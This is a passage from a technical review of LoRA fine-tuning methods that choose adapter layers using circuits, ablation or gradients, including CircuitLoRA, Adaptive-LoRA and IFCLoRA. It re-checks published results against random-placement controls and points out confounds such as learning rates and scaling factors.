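The comparison with rank 16 is slightly unfair to CircuitLoRA, whose average rank is 13. Uniform LoRA at rank 13 would have the same number of parameters. Linear interpolation between its results at ranks 8 and 16 gives an accuracy of about 85.6%, so CircuitLoRA's advantage at equal size would be closer to three points.

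The average difference between CircuitLoRA and rank-32 LoRA is negligible, and CircuitLoRA loses on five tasks. However, it trains only 10.2 million parameters instead of 25.2 million. Both numbers are small compared with the model's 1.4 billion parameters.

### The ranks in the larger configuration

Wang and colleagues also tested a larger version of CircuitLoRA. In their preprint, they label it 32/64, meaning rank 64 on the critical layers and rank 32 elsewhere, and report that its trainable parameters are 1.4248% of the total. The stated ranks are inconsistent with that percentage.

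The check is easy because the number of adapter parameters is proportional to the average rank. In the smaller configuration, the average is

(19 × 8 + 5 × 32) / 24 = 13

The published percentages for uniform LoRA are consistent with adapters on all four weight matrices of each block (two in attention and two in the MLP). Each unit of average rank then adds 786,432 parameters. An average rank of 13 gives 10.2 million, which is exactly the published 0.7175% of all parameters, including the adapters.

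| Ranks | Average rank | Trainable parameters | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/32 | 13 | 10.2 million | 0.7175% |
| 16/64 | 26 | 20.4 million | 1.4248% |
| 32/64 | 38.7 | 30.4 million | 2.10% |

The published 1.4248% matches ranks of 16 and 64 to the last digit, so it's likely that the label is wrong and the ordinary layers had rank 16.

The accuracies also suggest rank 16. The larger RandomLoRA did worse than uniform rank-32 LoRA on all nine tasks, by 1.2 points on average. If its ranks had been 32 and 64, it would have had at least as much capacity in every layer. This is weaker evidence than the parameter count, because different learning rates could also explain the result.

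The larger CircuitLoRA averaged 89.7%, which is 1.2 points above rank-32 LoRA and 2.4 above the larger RandomLoRA. It used 21% more parameters than rank-32 LoRA if its ranks were 32 and 64, but 19% fewer if they were 16 and 64. The likely labelling mistake therefore makes the method look less efficient than it was. The mistake doesn't affect the 2.46-point figure, which comes from the smaller configuration and also appears in the abstract of the ICML version.

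### Averages that look like single runs

The accuracies raise a question about the five seeds. The test set for multiplication and division has 400 problems, so the accuracy of one run must be a multiple of 0.25%. The mean of five runs can be any multiple of 0.05%, such as 95.85%.

Yet all nine accuracies that Wang and colleagues report for tuned models on this task, including those for the larger configuration, are multiples of 0.25%. If the means were equally likely to fall on any multiple of 0.05%, the chance of this would be about one in two million. The same pattern appears in the least common multiple task, which has 500 test problems. Each problem is worth 0.2%, and all nine accuracies are multiples of 0.2%.

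The published numbers therefore look like results of single runs. This could be innocent, for example if the researchers reported the median run instead of the mean. But the results would then be noisier than averages of five, and the researchers give no standard deviations to show by how much.

Some of the gains amount to only a few test problems. CircuitLoRA answers 384 multiplication and division problems correctly, compared with 382 for rank-16 LoRA, and 463 least common multiple problems, compared with 456. On the larger test sets of 1,000 problems, an accuracy near 80% has a sampling error of about 1.3 points from the choice of problems, and variation between training runs adds to this. Sampling error could explain several of the smaller gains, but not the 8.8-point gain on sequences.

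The lead over RandomLoRA is more convincing because it appears on all nine tasks, although five of them are versions of the same task. It would be weaker evidence about the critical layers if the researchers tried only one set of random layers for each task, or one for all tasks, because that set could have been unusually poor by chance.

### Learning rates and scaling factors

Besides rank, the methods differed in learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. CircuitLoRA used a separate rate for its critical layers and always trained the other layers at 3 × 10⁻⁴, the rate that uniform LoRA used in most runs. The table compares the rates of rank-16 LoRA with those of the critical layers in the smaller CircuitLoRA.

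| Task | Rate of rank-16 LoRA (× 10⁻⁴) | Rate of critical layers (× 10⁻⁴) | Gain over rank-16 LoRA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 3 | 6 | 8.8 |
| Linear functions | 3 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Add/subtract, mean of five ranges | 3 | 4 or 5 | 1.9 |
| Least common multiple | 4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Multiply/divide | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

The gain was largest where the critical layers had the highest learning rate and smallest where they had the lowest. Five kinds of task are too few to establish a connection, and sequences also responded most to higher rank in uniform LoRA. But the learning rate could plausibly explain the differences, because the runs were short. On multiplication and division, two passes through 1,600 training problems took 100 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up during the first 50. In a run this short, accuracy may depend more on how fast the adapters learn than on how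 much they can store.

The most useful missing run would therefore train rank-16 LoRA on sequences, using a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ in every layer. If it also reached about 92%, the critical layers would not be needed to explain the gain.

Other experiments show that learning rates can have effects of this size. LoRA+, a variant of uniform LoRA, keeps the rank the same but gives matrix B a higher learning rate than matrix A. In *IFCLoRA* (Zhang, Liu and Cheng, 2026), LoRA+ scored 71.3% on the GSM8K word problems with LLaMA-3.1-8B, against 67.8% for ordinary LoRA, and 52.0% against 42.1% with LLaMA-2-7B. These models are larger and the task is different, but the gains are as big as those of CircuitLoRA and involve no choice of layers.

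If RandomLoRA's enlarged layers had the same learning rates as CircuitLoRA's critical layers, the comparison could rule out this explanation, and the four-point gap would be good evidence that the choice of layers matters. If RandomLoRA used the ordinary rate everywhere, the gap combines the effects of layer choice and learning rate. Wang and colleagues list rates for uniform LoRA, full fine-tuning and CircuitLoRA, but not for RandomLoRA.

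RandomLoRA's results are also surprisingly poor. It has 62% more trainable parameters than rank-8 LoRA, but scored only 0.4 points higher on average and did worse on three tasks. Judging by the results for ranks 8 and 16, spreading the same extra parameters evenly over all layers should have gained about 1.2 points. Random layers may be a bad place for extra rank, but something in the training settings may also have lowered its scores.

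One possible explanation is the scaling factor α/r. CircuitLoRA's algorithm uses one α for the critical layers and another for the rest, but the researchers do not list the values. If α was the same everywhere, the scaling factor in the enlarged layers was a quarter of that in the others. A higher learning rate could partly make up for this in CircuitLoRA, and RandomLoRA would be at a disadvantage if it was trained without the higher rate. If α was larger for the critical layers, that alone may have made them learn faster.

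Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* that α and the learning rate work differently, and that α has the stronger influence on how well LoRA trains. Matching the learning rates would therefore not be enough for a fair comparison.

*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner design for a related method. Its software library can restrict fine-tuning to the parameters that matter most in a circuit. To test whether the circuit helps, the paper compares this with training the same number of randomly chosen parameters with the same recipe, so only the choice of parameters differs. The paper also proposes extracting the circuit several times and measuring how much the final result varies.

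For CircuitLoRA, the equivalent would be four sets of runs with the same scaling factor, pairing either critical or random layers with either a raised or an ordinary learning rate. If the critical layers did better than the random ones at both learning rates, their location would clearly matter.

Even that would not prove that circuits are necessary. Edge changes were concentrated in the middle layers on every task, so enlarging the adapters in five fixed middle layers might work just as well. Another simple option is to enlarge the adapters in the layers whose weights changed most during the first training run. Neither alternative requires a circuit, and a comparison with RandomLoRA does not test either one.

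Another risk is that the researchers extracted the circuits from the same held-out problems they used to measure accuracy, which would have let the test answers influence the choice of layers. The effect would probably be small, because the method can only choose among 42,504 sets of five layers. Picking the learning rates by test accuracy would be a bigger problem, since CircuitLoRA had an extra rate to adjust for each task.

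No other group seems to have published a replication that could settle these questions. Zhang, Liu and Cheng compared their own method for allocating rank with nine other adapter methods, but not with CircuitLoRA.

### The cost of the first training run

The engineer already has a fine-tuned model by the time CircuitLoRA has identified the critical layers. If the first run used uniform LoRA at rank 32, its average accuracy on the nine tasks is 88.5%. Extracting two circuits and training again would raise the average to 88.7% with the smaller CircuitLoRA or 89.7% with the larger one.

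In a summary for general readers, Wang and colleagues write that their method makes fine-tuning "faster, more efficient, and more transparent". The second run trains fewer parameters than rank-32 LoRA, but the whole procedure takes two runs and two circuit extractions instead of one run, so it can hardly be faster for a single task.

Other methods also use training time to find the right ranks. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes ALoRA, which trains the adapters, estimates their importance by removing parts of them, moves rank to where it seems most useful, and trains further. ALoRA continues from the model it has already trained, whereas CircuitLoRA starts again from the untuned one. AdaLoRA needs only one training run, and some methods choose the ranks before training.

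CircuitLoRA's first run would be easier to justify if the critical layers were useful for more than one task. An engineer could then analyse a few basic skills once and use the results for later tasks that combine them.

### Reusing circuits for two-step arithmetic

Wang and colleagues tested this with two-step problems such as "(61 − 45) × 45 =", which combine addition or subtraction with multiplication or division. The untuned model solved 0.9% of them. The researchers merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, and used this union circuit to choose the critical layers. For comparison, they also chose layers using circuits from the two-step task itself.

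| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 60.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 61.1% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 64.7% |
| RandomLoRA 8/32 | 62.3% |
| CircuitLoRA 8/32, union circuit | 65.5% |
| CircuitLoRA 8/32, two-step circuit | 67.2% |

The union circuit did 3.2 points better than random layers and 0.8 points better than rank-32 LoRA, and it came within 1.7 points of the two-step circuit. This is encouraging for reuse, but the learning rates and scaling factors raise the same doubts as before. The union also saves work only if tuned models for both subtasks already exist, since otherwise an engineer would have to train two models to find the circuit instead of one.

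The researchers also counted how many of their highest-scoring edges the circuits share:

| Circuits compared | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and two-step | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Add/subtract and multiply/divide | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Add/subtract and sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

They conclude that the union approximately represents the two-step circuit. At 1,000 edges, however, the two share less than half of their edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.31. A better test would compare the two-step circuit with the multiplication and division circuits separately. If each matched it as well as the union does, merging them would add nothing.

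The wording of the prompts could explain part of the overlap. The examples for the two-step task and for multiplication and division begin with the same instruction to calculate an arithmetic expression and give only the final answer, while sequence problems have a different one. Edges that process the instruction or prepare a numerical answer could therefore appear in several circuits, whatever the calculation.

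The corrupted prompts also limit how much of the two-step calculation the circuit can capture. In both of the researchers' examples, only the last number changes, as when "(43 − 7) × 21" becomes "(43 − 7) × 88". A model like Pythia processes text from left to right, so its activations up to the multiplication sign are identical in the two prompts. If the model computes 43 − 7 while processing the brackets, EAP-IG cannot detect that step, and the two-step circuit may mainly describe the second step.

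The accuracy results don't depend on what the circuit represents, since the critical layers only have to be good places for extra rank. But the experiment didn't include a run with critical layers from an unrelated task, such as least common multiples. If those layers did as well as the union's critical layers, the method would have found layers that are useful for arithmetic or fine-tuning in general, and combining the circuits of the right subtasks would be unnecessary.

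## Trials that choose adapter layers before training

CircuitLoRA can choose layers only after a first fine-tuning run. Several methods from 2026 try to skip that run by using the untuned model to predict where adapters will help. They run the model on a few examples of the task and score its layers or weight matrices. They then train adapters only in those with the best scores, or give those adapters more rank. Circuits change during tuning, especially on tasks the model can't yet do, so the scores may be out of date before training ends.

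Two of the methods, Adaptive-LoRA and IFCLoRA, base their scores on ablation, a technique from interpretability research. They switch off parts of the model one at a time and measure what changes. Ablation alone doesn't identify a circuit, which must be able to perform the task while the rest of the model is corrupted. It shows only that the model behaves differently without a given layer, which may be because every task needs that layer.

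### Important layers in models with adapters

In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) first studied models that already had adapters. They trained rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model, for each of four datasets: Chinese instructions, English instructions, programming tasks and dialogues. They then intervened on the attention output and the MLP output of each layer in turn, and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's preferred next token. They call this path patching, but the score reflects a block's entire output, not just the signal along one chosen path.

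Zuo and colleagues listed the seven highest-scoring layers for each of the four datasets. The lists had an average Jaccard overlap of 39.5%. The lists for the Chinese and English instructions shared six layers, while three other pairs shared only the model's first three layers, which appeared in all four lists. Zuo and colleagues conclude that engineers should choose layers separately for each task.

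Some of the difference between the lists is probably noise. When the researchers repeatedly chose seven layers in an untuned model of this size, using new examples of the same task each time, the overlap was 0.65, or about 5.5 shared layers. The average across tasks was 3.8. The two figures come from slightly different scores, but they suggest that the task matters and that close to half of the difference would appear even if the task stayed the same.

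These scores also seem to reflect mainly the original model rather than the adapters. MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect and attention for 41.6%, although every adapter was in an attention layer. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to MLPs processing the changes that the adapters make upstream. But the MLP share was almost the same without any adapters, at 56–60% on the three datasets they checked.

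### The Adaptive-LoRA score

Adaptive-LoRA applies a similar test to the untuned model, before any training. For each layer l it sets the attention output to zero, then separately the MLP output, and adds up the two effects:

I_l = (1/N) Σ [ |p(t\*) − p_A(t\*)| + |p(t\*) − p_M(t\*)| ], summed over N example prompts

Here t\* is the intact model's most probable token, p(t\*) is its probability, and p_A and p_M are the probabilities of t\* without the layer's attention and without its MLP, respectively. Suppose p(t\*) is 0.60 on some prompt. Removing the attention in layer 5 lowers it to 0.45, and removing the MLP instead raises it to 0.70. The layer scores 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 on that prompt. The method averages each layer's scores over all the prompts, selects the top 30% of layers, and trains ordinary adapters of equal rank in those layers only.

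The model's preferred token may be wrong, so the score measures how much a layer affects the model's current answer, not how much it helps with the correct one. This seems to matter little. When the researchers used the correct answer instead, on 500 labelled problems, the chosen layers had an overlap of 0.81 with the original choice and accuracy changed by 0.2 points.

The method assumes that the layers an untuned model depends on are also good places for adapters. To support this, Zuo and colleagues ranked the layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B by their scores before training and their contributions after it. Across five adapter configurations, the rank correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, and five of the top seven layers were always the same. This is weak support if the later score also includes the block's original contribution, as its definition suggests, because a layer that was essential before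 training will probably stay essential even if its adapter learns nothing.

In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) measured how much the loss rises when a model skips a layer and how large an update LoRA training makes to that layer. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the layer rankings on these two measures were negatively correlated. Skipping early layers raised the loss most, while late layers received the largest updates. Full fine-tuning gave the same pattern, so LoRA was not the cause. In two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the correlation was close to zero.

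Adaptive-LoRA may therefore place many of its adapters where ordinary training changes the model least. The same finding undermines the idea that ablation reveals where learning will happen. CircuitLoRA, which follows the changes that training makes, could pick quite different layers in the same model. Adaptive-LoRA's choice could still work, because a large update isn't necessarily a useful one. Abbes and colleagues also trained models on two tasks in a row, adapting only a few layers. Transformers forgot more of the first task when the adapted layers were those with the largest updates than when they were those with the smallest.

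### Accuracy with 30% of the layers

The main trial used Qwen2.5-1.5B and adapted 8 of its 28 layers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on eight tests of common sense and three of mathematics. LoRA+ is uniform LoRA with a higher learning rate for matrix B.

| Rank | Common sense: LoRA | LoRA+ | Adaptive-LoRA | Maths: LoRA | LoRA+ | Adaptive-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 49.8 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 34.9 |
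| 8 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 55.1 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 39.6 |
| 16 | 56.9 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.9 | 43.3 |
| 32 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 45.5 | 47.3 | 47.8 |

At rank 16, Adaptive-LoRA scored 59.1% on common-sense tasks with 0.85 million adapter parameters, while uniform LoRA scored 56.9% with 2.98 million. LoRA+, which involves no layer selection, closes nearly half of this score gap and most of the gap in mathematics.

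These results come from single runs. In further trials with three runs each, on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the average gain over uniform LoRA ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 points. The gain was smallest for the Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, at 0.2–0.5 points, so the benefit for models of that size is a smaller adapter rather than better answers.

Some of the larger gains are fragile. On Qwen2.5-3B, Adaptive-LoRA led by 1.9 points at rank 16, but most of this came from one test, PIQA, where uniform LoRA scored only 60.6%. Uniform LoRA scored 76.0% on PIQA at rank 8 and 74.2% at rank 32, so the low rank-16 score was probably due to chance. Without PIQA, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points. If each method uses its best rank for each test, Adaptive-LoRA leads by 0.2 points on seven of the eight commonsense tests and by 0.4 on the other. The lead in mathematics is more robust,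 at 1.8–2.8 points.

The published averages also vary for what looks like the same setup. Rank-16 LoRA on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with 10,000 training examples averages 66.9% in one table and 58.1% in another. That difference is several times larger than any gain from choosing layers.

### Random, first and last layers

Adaptive-LoRA's lead over uniform LoRA doesn't prove that it chose the right layers, because any eight layers might have done better than all 28. Zuo and colleagues tested this separately by training a 36-layer model on the Chinese instructions and measuring its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

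| Choice of layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 20 layers | 28 layers | All 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ablation scores | 21.05 | 17.11 | 12.32 | 9.04 | 6.97 | 5.75 |
| First layers | 21.06 | 17.32 | 14.06 | 9.77 | 6.55 | 5.75 |
| Last layers | 24.86 | 19.79 | 15.00 | 10.33 | 8.04 | 5.75 |
| Random layers | 24.62 | 19.48 | 16.42 | 9.84 | 7.30 | 5.75 |

The layers chosen by ablation did better than random ones at every size in the table smaller than the full 36 layers, with 25% lower perplexity at 12 layers. But taking the first layers worked nearly as well with four or eight layers and better with 28, which fits the early layers' high ablation scores. An engineer could therefore get much of the benefit without running the model to choose layers. Ablation clearly beat taking the first layers only at around 12 to 20 layers.

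Adapting every layer gave the best perplexity, less than half that of adapting the best 12 layers. This is hard to reconcile with the main trial, where adapting 30% of the layers beat adapting all of them. One possible reason is that more capacity helps a model closely fit the wording of its training data, which improves perplexity but not multiple-choice scores.

Another experiment casts doubt on whether layers need to be chosen separately for each task. The researchers trained Qwen-3B on the English instructions, using layers they had chosen with either the same instructions or programming tasks. Accuracy was 75.2% with layers chosen using the instructions, 73.5% with layers chosen using the programming tasks, and 70.2% with random layers. If the random run used the same training data, the layers chosen for the wrong task still gave about two thirds of the gain over random layers. The score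 used to choose layers may therefore mostly measure properties of the model that don't depend on the task.

### Paths through IFCLoRA's graph

IFCLoRA comes closer to circuit analysis, because it considers how parts of the model affect one another. Zhang and colleagues treat each query, key, value and output matrix in the attention layers as a node, which makes 128 nodes in a 32-layer model. The method then works as follows:

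1. Set one node's output to zero, run the model again, and measure how much the outputs of the next 15 nodes change. These changes are the edge weights.
2. Divide each node's outgoing weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Starting from the input, follow the edges forward for up to 15 steps and reduce the influence by 15% at each step. Do the same backwards from the output.
4. Multiply each node's forward value by its backward value to get its path score.
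5. Combine the path score with a gradient score, and divide a fixed total of rank among the nodes.

A node gets a high path score only if influence from the input reaches it and its own influence reaches the output. One with a forward value of 0.8 and a backward value of 0.1 scores 0.08, while one with 0.4 for both scores 0.16. (The method then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.)

This graph still isn't a circuit, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't try to recover one. Its edges measure how much later activations change, whether or not the answer changes. They also include indirect effects through other components, whereas an EAP-IG edge is a direct connection. The graph has no separate nodes for MLPs, and the method doesn't isolate a subgraph and test whether it can perform the task.

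The gradient score estimates how strongly a node's output affects the loss on the correct answer. It multiplies the output by its gradient and divides the result by the average for that type of matrix. The combined score gives the path most of the weight:

combined score = path^0.75 × gradient^0.25

To turn these scores into ranks, the method standardizes them and applies a softmax with temperature 0.8, which gives each node's share of the total rank. Each node's rank must be between 2 and 32.

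The following invented example has four nodes and a total rank of 32, so uniform LoRA would give each a rank of 8.

| Node | Path score | Gradient score | Combined | Share of 32 | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 21.9 | 21 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.66 | 6.4 | 6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.1 | 3 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 2 |

Rounding down and raising D to the minimum happen to give a total of exactly 32. Otherwise, the method would add or remove one unit at a time until the total was 32. B and C have the same path score, but B gets twice the rank because its gradient is three times as large. A's path score is less than twice B's, but A gets most of the rank because the exponential magnifies differences.

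Allocations with the same total rank can have different numbers of parameters, because each unit of rank adds more parameters to a larger matrix. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the query and output matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, but the key and value matrices are only 4,096 by 1,024. One unit of rank therefore adds 8,192 parameters to a query matrix and 5,120 to a key matrix. With a minimum rank of 2, an allocation that strongly favours one size of matrix could have up to 17% more or fewer parameters than uniform LoRA. These figures are the writer's own calculations from the model's dimensions. In LLaMA-2-7B, all four matrices are the same size, so allocations with the same total rank have the same number of parameters.

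### The shuffled-rank control

Zhang and colleagues tested IFCLoRA on GSM8K with an average rank of 8. The table gives mean accuracy over three seeds.

| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform LoRA | 67.78% | 42.08% |
| IFCLoRA ranks, shuffled | 68.84% | 46.37% |
| IFCLoRA ranks, ordinary starting values | 71.14% | 51.66% |
| Full IFCLoRA | 72.53% | 55.62% |

The full IFCLoRA method beat uniform LoRA by 4.75 points on the newer model and 13.5 on the older one. Part of this gain comes from the adapters' starting values. IFCLoRA sets them so that the adapters first write along directions in which the node's output moved during the ablations. With ordinary starting values, changing only the ranks gained 3.4 and 9.6 points.

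The shuffled control keeps the same set of ranks but assigns them to the wrong nodes. Shuffling lowered scores by 2.3 points on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 5.3 on LLaMA-2-7B, well beyond the variation between seeds. It doesn't change the number of parameters on LLaMA-2-7B, so parameter count can't explain the difference there. These results are better evidence for informed placement than anything in the Adaptive-LoRA trials, although if all three runs used the same shuffle, an unlucky one could exaggerate the effect.

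The control doesn't establish that the paths caused IFCLoRA's gain, because shuffling also moves rank between types of matrix, for example from a value matrix to a key matrix. Hu and colleagues found in the original LoRA study that the type of matrix affects accuracy, so IFCLoRA could have gained simply by giving more rank to the right types. Shuffling ranks only among matrices of the same type would test this.

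The shuffled ranks still beat uniform LoRA, by 1.1 and 4.3 points. The scaling factor α/r may explain this, because nodes with a low rank get a larger factor and may learn faster. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues gave all nodes the same factor while keeping the ranks in their intended places, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. They report no such test for the shuffled ranks or for LLaMA-2-7B, where the unexplained gain is largest.

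### Gradient-based rivals

IFCLoRA's results look less unusual beside methods that use no graph. AdaLoRA starts with more rank than it needs and reduces it during training. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) describes it as splitting each adapter into separate directions, each with its own strength, and removing the least important ones. AdaLoRA calculates importance by multiplying weights by their gradients, a score that *FlexLoRA* (2026) criticises as noisy and unstable from one training step to the next. GoRA uses gradients computed before training to set the ranks and the adapters' starting values.

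In the IFCLoRA trials with LLaMA-3.1-8B, AdaLoRA scored 70.63% on GSM8K and GoRA scored 72.23%, 0.3 points behind IFCLoRA. With LLaMA-2-7B, AdaLoRA scored 50.72% and GoRA scored 54.18%, 1.4 points behind IFCLoRA. Across both models, IFCLoRA and GoRA each won two of the four comparisons on programming and open-ended questions. With ordinary starting values, IFCLoRA's ranks did slightly worse than the uniform ranks of LoRA+ on both models.

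*Aletheia* (Saket, 2026) uses gradients more simply. It runs five batches of training data through the model, sums the gradient sizes in each layer, and trains adapters only in the half of the layers with the largest totals. Across ten models, training was 16–28% faster than with adapters in every layer. General knowledge scores stayed within about two points, but they were measured on only 200 questions, so each answer is worth half a point. Saket trained three models for 25% more steps to use up the saved time, but their loss on held-out text was still 10–18% higher than with uniform LoRA.

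Saket didn't compare the chosen half with a random half, so the trial shows that half the layers can be enough, but not that the layers chosen by gradient were the best ones. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) includes such a comparison for reinforcement learning. With the same total rank, uniform LoRA scored 74.5% on GSM8K, ranks proportional to the gradients scored 70.0%, and random ranks scored 67.5%. These are single runs on 200 questions, so the order could be due to chance. The gradients were also unusually even, with the largest layer's only 2.2 times the smallest's, so a selector would have little basis for favoring some layers over others.

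### Layers that change their input most

A layer that hardly changes the vectors passing through it may be a poor place for an adapter. In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each layer's input and output using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether examples that are close together in one set of vectors are also close together in the other. They adapt the half of the layers with the lowest similarity. The table compares GSM8K results for this method with those for adapting every layer or only the middle half.

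| Model | All layers | Least similar half | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 42.85% | 47.28% | 45.33% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.50% | 72.76% | 71.95% |
| Gemma-7B | 75.11% | 74.58% | 76.72% |

Choosing layers by similarity score beat uniform LoRA on two of the three models, but the researchers took the uniform LoRA results from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain some of the gain. Adapting only the middle half of the layers is a fairer comparison because they trained that version themselves. Across four tests and three models with ordinary LoRA, each approach won six of the twelve comparisons. However, the middle half did badly on a programming test with Mistral, scoring 7.6 points below the layers chosen by similarity.

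The researchers also tried moving the saved rank into the chosen layers, which is close to what CircuitLoRA does. In RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, they doubled the rank in the chosen half of the layers so that the number of adapter parameters matched uniform LoRA. The average score over eight language tests rose by only 0.09 points.

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, choose layers by a simpler similarity score, the angle between a layer's input and output vectors, and compare them with random sets of the same number of layers. In four models, adapters in the chosen layers gave mathematics scores 0.5–1.6 points higher than adapters in random layers. The advantage was larger in preserving other abilities, as models trained on mathematics scored 1.4–7.7 points higher on common sense when the adapters were in the chosen layers.

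Not every selection method does better than choosing layers at random. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B reached 39.8% accuracy on a scheduling task with adapters in eight layers chosen by probing the model's activations, and 40.7% with adapters in eight random layers.

### Circuit information and gradient scores

Gradient scores take little compute, so circuit-based methods need to add something to them to be worth using. At the level of whole layers, they may add little. Abbes and colleagues found that ranking transformer layers by gradient score gives much the same order as ranking them by the effect of skipping each one. Pang and colleagues found that layers with less similar inputs and outputs tend to have higher gradient scores, with rank correlations of −0.76 to −0.91 across eight combinations of model and task. All three measures may therefore often select similar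 layers.

IFCLoRA provides the only direct evidence that a graph helps. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues allocated ranks using the path score alone, the gradient score alone, or both. The combination did best, followed by the path score. But the comparison may have put the gradient score at a disadvantage. The method divides gradient scores by the average for each type of matrix, so they can't assign more rank to one type overall, whereas path scores can. The path score may also assign more rank to the wide query and output matrices, because their outputs contain more numbers and so can change more in total. Extra rank in these matrices adds more parameters than it would in narrower ones.

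Real circuit scores have a different limitation. EAP-IG is itself a gradient method, and much of its extra information disappears when researchers add up edges. A head influences the rest of the model only through its outgoing edges. By the chain rule of calculus, the scores of all those edges therefore add up to

Σ score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (average gradient at the output of u), summed over all later nodes v

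The right-hand side is an ordinary gradient score for the head, applied to the difference between the corrupted and clean prompts, and requires no graph.

The graph adds information beyond a gradient score for each head only if researchers drop weak edges or ignore the signs before adding the edge scores. Suppose a head has three outgoing edges with scores of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Their sum is 0.2, which a gradient score for the head would also give. The sum of their absolute values is 0.6, which shows that the head has larger effects that partly cancel out. CircuitLoRA adds up absolute changes, so it can pick up such heads, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether this improves the choice of layers.

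A direct test would be to extract an EAP-IG circuit from the untuned model and rank the layers twice, once by their edges in the circuit and once by the gradient scores of their heads and MLPs. If adapters with the same ranks, starting values and learning rates did equally well in the top layers from each ranking, engineers could choose layers by gradient scores without extracting a circuit.

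## Trials against random placement, and why placement sometimes matters

A method for choosing which parts of a model to train has to beat random choice as well as other scoring methods. Two studies from May 2026 made the comparison with random choice their main experiment. One found that training guided by a circuit did no better than training random parts of the model. The other found that placement hardly matters in most supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, but can determine whether reinforcement learning works.

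### Training a fifth of the components

Chen and colleagues, who had measured how far circuits move when all weights can change, also tested whether the starting circuit is a good guide to which weights to train. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B in three ways. One run trained everything, one trained only the 800 most important components in the untuned model's circuit, and one trained 800 random components. In the last two, all other weights stayed frozen. A component here is a single weight matrix, and the model has 4,160 of them, so 800 is about a fifth. (The total is the writer's own count, from four matrices for each of 1,024 heads and two for each of 32 MLPs.)

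The random set had the same mix of attention and MLP matrices as the circuit. Without this precaution the comparison would be unfair, because one MLP matrix in Mistral-7B has 112 times as many weights as one head's query matrix.

On arithmetic, training only the circuit gave higher accuracy than training the whole model, but training randomly chosen components worked about as well. Both approaches also beat full training on the other four target tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gain may come simply from training fewer weights, which makes the task easier to optimise.

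Their account of the arithmetic runs is inconsistent, though. They write that accuracy never rose above its starting level, because arithmetic conflicted with OpenBookQA, the science questions in the same training mix. Yet one of their tables shows the same model gaining 33 points on arithmetic with full training alongside OpenBookQA.

They also varied the number of trained components from 500 to 4,000. Averaged over the nine sizes, arithmetic accuracy was almost the same with the circuit (73.7%) as with random components (73.4%). They nevertheless write that larger circuits beat random sets, and that 3,000–3,500 components work best because a set that large includes matrices that become important only during training. A gap at 3,000 components would be weak evidence for the circuit, since a random set of that size already contains about 72% of it. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was about 25% with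 either choice, which is the guessing rate for four-option questions, so these runs can't show which choice better protects existing abilities.

Seth and colleagues got a similar result with EAP-IG scores. They trained only 30% of the weights in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 67.0% with the highest-scoring weights and 66.3% with random ones, a difference of two questions out of 300. Across 16 combinations of model and scoring method, the highest-scoring weights did 0.1 points worse than random ones on average. Freezing most of the model did protect its general ability to predict text. Perplexity rose from 11 to between 12 and 14 whether they trained high-scoring or random weights, but to between 14 and 22 when they trained all the weights.

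### Unlearning knowledge and unlearning a skill

Other studies have reported that targeting the right components clearly beats choosing them at random. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because those studies mostly edited or removed factual knowledge. Such tasks rely more on MLPs, which change less during training than other parts of a circuit, so a circuit found early in training stays accurate for longer.

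To test this, they trained Mistral-7B to fail at either a knowledge task or a skill task while keeping its accuracy on OpenBookQA. The knowledge task was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and the skill task was pattern completion. The last column shows how far the attention part of the circuit moved.

| Task to unlearn | Weights trained | Errors on that task | Accuracy on OpenBookQA | Attention distance |
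|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | all | 68.5% | 46.7% | 0.84 |
| Biology | random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 1.12 |
| Biology | circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 1.05 |
| Pattern completion | all | 87.3% | 32.4% | 1.25 |
| Pattern completion | random | 95.2% | 35.9% | 1.59 |
| Pattern completion | circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% | 1.56 |

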